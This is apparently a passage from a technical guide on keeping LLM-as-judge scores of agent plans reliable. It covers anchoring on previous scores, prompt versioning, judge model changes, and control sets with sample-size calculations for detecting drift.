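It's also unclear whether this is anchoring in the usual sense, where an estimate moves towards a number seen earlier. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 averaged 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt included a previous score. A previous score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9, so GPT-4.1 may have treated any failing score as a sign that the text had faults. On one of the summaries, though, each additional point in the old score raised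 the new one by about 0.27, which looks more like anchoring.

All the old scores were below the pass mark, so the study doesn't show whether a high one would inflate the next score. The prompt with an old score also included an attempt number, which may itself have affected the new score.

**Warnings and step-by-step reasoning.** Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies with GPT-4.1 on a single summary. One told the judge to analyse each criterion separately before scoring, and the other told it to disregard previous scores and attempt numbers:

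| Prompt | Without history | With an old score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

Neither remedy reduced the shift. With the warning, the size of the old score stopped mattering, but its presence still lowered the new one.

The warning worked better in a separate test, where GPT-4.1 sorted 219 commercial messages into three categories, including compliant and prohibited. With the standard prompt, adding a wrong earlier label cut its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the label was included.

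Since the warning doesn't work reliably, the safest approach is to keep old scores out of the prompt by scoring each plan in a new conversation that contains only the fixed instructions, the request, the tools and the plan. Repeatability tests also need new conversations. If a developer asks for a second score in the same conversation, the judge can repeat the first one, which would make it look more reliable than it is.

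The few-shot examples also contain scores, which may bias the judge. Because the examples are the same for every plan, this bias stays fairly constant across sessions, and the developer can measure it along with the rest of the judge's bias. The effect of a score left over from an earlier plan is less constant because that score changes from plan to plan.

### Edited prompts

Edits that seem harmless can change scores, as the tests with reordered and relabelled score descriptions showed. The simplest protection is to number each version of the prompt, store that number with every score, and compare scores only within a version. Changing the few-shot examples, their order or the model's settings also creates a new version.

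*How many prompts, models, and runs?* distinguishes between rewording a prompt and changing what it measures. By that standard, adding a criterion changes what the prompt measures. For example, if a developer adds a rule that wrong arguments don't meet a need, coverage scores should fall, and the fall isn't a sign that the judge has become unreliable.

Another approach is to vary the prompt on purpose and average the results. *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a test of agents that use tools, has an LLM rate completed runs from 1 to 10 on qualities such as whether each tool suited its subtask. It shuffles the order of the rubric's criteria five times without changing the wording, then averages the five sets of scores.

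Three judge models scored 50 tasks, both with one unshuffled prompt and with five shuffled ones. For each task, the standard deviation of the three models' scores was divided by their mean. This ratio averaged 16.8% with the single prompt and 15.1% with the shuffled prompts. Three people also rated how far they agreed with the scores, from 0 to 2, and their average rating rose from 1.24 with the single prompt to 1.43 with the shuffled ones.

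Averaging, rather than shuffling, could explain some or all of these gains, because one call was compared with five. Scoring each task five times with the same order would have separated the two effects. The first measure also shows how much different models disagree, not how much one judge's scores depend on the order.

Shuffling still makes sense if a developer already intends to average several calls, because it requires no extra calls and the averaging reduces any effect of the order. With a single call per plan, shuffling would add variation to the scores, so a fixed order is better.

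The effect of a prompt edit can depend on the judge model, so an edit that raises one judge's scores may lower another's. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) measured the sources of variance in scores across several tasks and languages. The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variance and the prompting strategy only 1.2%, but the interaction between them explained 5.6%. A developer who switches models therefore can't assume that a prompt tuned on the old one will work equally well on the new one.

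### A changed model

Scores from two models given the same prompt usually differ by much more than one model's scores vary between runs. When Dalerci and colleagues had three models score the same outputs, the standard deviation between judges was 0.10 to 0.22 on a 0–1 scale, two to four times as large as the variation between runs of one judge. Schreiber and Goldstein found that GPT-4.1 mini's scores differed from Claude Haiku's by 2.27 points on average, even though Haiku's own scores hardly ever changed between runs.

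Judge models differ in leniency, and averaging repeated calls to the same model can't remove that difference. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), differences between judges' average scores accounted for over 94% of the variance in benchmark results when each judge scored each answer once.

Switching to a new version of the same model can also make scores inconsistent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a pipeline that used Mistral Small 3.1 to select the top 30% of a set of proposals. When the pipeline switched to version 3.2 with the same prompt and threshold, 59% of the selection changed. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so its scores barely distinguished them. The study's results also contradict the common assumption that newer models are stricter.

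Yang and colleagues tested whether upgrades make judges more accurate. They compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax's M2 series on four sets of human-labelled examples. Only two of the 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions showed a clear change. Both were improvements from Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter model to its 4-billion-parameter one, including a rise from 46.3% to 61.7% on the tricky pairs. Neighbouring MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 percentage points on the sets of paired answers, and no difference was statistically significant.

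A developer still can't assume that swapping MiniMax releases is safe, because two judges with equal accuracy can make different mistakes. If each gives the right pass–fail verdict on 80% of plans, they could disagree on as many as 40%. Most of the test also involved choosing between two answers, so it provides little evidence about whether scores would shift up or down.

Bands and demonstrations may sometimes narrow the gap between models. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Gemma 27B scored lower than the other judges with a zero-shot prompt (one without demonstrations), but its scores fell within their range under the other prompting strategies. This is only one model, and better prompts don't remove the differences between all judges.

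It's safest to request a dated version of the model, if the provider offers one, instead of a name that always points to the latest release. Using a dated version prevents silent updates until the provider retires it. For example, Schreiber and Goldstein used a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 from October 2025.

### A control set of fixed plans

Suppose the average coverage score for an agent's plans falls from 7.5 to 6.8 in a week. Either the agent has got worse or the judge has become stricter, and the scores alone can't show which. *Who Drifted* (2026) separates these explanations by having the current judge regularly rescore items from a fixed set that people have already scored. A change in the agent can't affect these old items, so if their scores also fall by 0.7, the judge has become stricter.

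A developer can detect a change in the judge's scoring by comparing its new scores for the control plans with its earlier ones, but also needs human scores to tell whether the change made the judge more or less accurate.

**How many plans are enough?** For each control plan, subtract the old score from the new one. If these differences have a standard deviation of $s$, the number of plans needed to detect an average drift of $\delta$ points is about

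$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of checks when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching a drift of that size. For a drift of half a point, $n$ is about 31 times $s^2$.

If a single score has a noise variance of $\sigma^2$, the difference between two scores has a variance of $2\sigma^2$, because both are noisy. Averaging four scores per plan in each session cuts this to a quarter. The numbers of plans needed to detect a half-point drift are:

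| Noise in one score (standard deviation) | One score per session | Average of four scores | Average of four, after an uneven change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 16 | 4 | 36 |
| 1 point | 63 | 16 | 48 |
| 1.7 points | 182 | 46 | 77 |

(These are approximations. For sets of fewer than about 20 plans, it's sensible to add a few more.)

The noise level in the first row is close to that of Dalerci and colleagues' judge, and the level in the last row matches that of Jia and colleagues' plan-quality judge before they refined its rubric. After refinement, the noise fell to about 0.8 points on a 0–10 scale, so a better rubric can also allow a much smaller control set.

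The last column is for a change that shifts some plans' scores more than others', as a new model probably would. It assumes that these shifts have a standard deviation of 1 point across plans. Extra calls don't reduce this variation, so a developer has to add plans instead.

About 60 plans, each scored once per session, is a reasonable start for a judge with 1 point of noise. A judge's noise is unknown at first, so the developer should measure it by scoring the whole set twice on the first day. If these first scores will serve as the baseline for months, it's worth averaging several runs, because any error in the baseline affects every later comparison.

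A daily check with a 5% false-alarm rate will signal a drift that isn't there about once every 20 days, and more often if the developer checks coverage and relevance separately. The developer can rescore the set before acting, or lower the rate to 1%, which raises the 63 plans in the table to 94. *Who Drifted* uses a statistical method that controls false alarms no matter how often somebody checks. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) suggests control charts such as CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time and so can catch a slow drift that no single session would reveal.

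A new judge model might score bad plans 1 point higher and good plans 1 point lower, which compresses the scale but leaves the average unchanged if there are equal numbers of each. The control set should therefore contain plans from every score band, including several near the pass mark and both kinds of empty plan. The developer can then compare the shift in each band and count how many plans have crossed the pass mark.

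*Causal Judge Evaluation* also recommends comparing the old and new rankings with Kendall's tau, a correlation based on how many pairs of plans stay in the same order. This can reveal changes that don't affect the average score.

The developer shouldn't use control plans as few-shot examples or to fit a correction for the judge's scores, because they may then show less drift than ordinary plans do. The judge should score control plans with the same prompt and settings as ordinary plans, using a new conversation for each plan.

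When the control set shows drift, the four tests at the start of this section can help find the cause. An old score in the context or an accidental edit is easy to fix. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the developer has to measure the new judge's bias against human scores and fit a new correction. The developer then also has to rescore any plans from before the change that will be compared with new ones.
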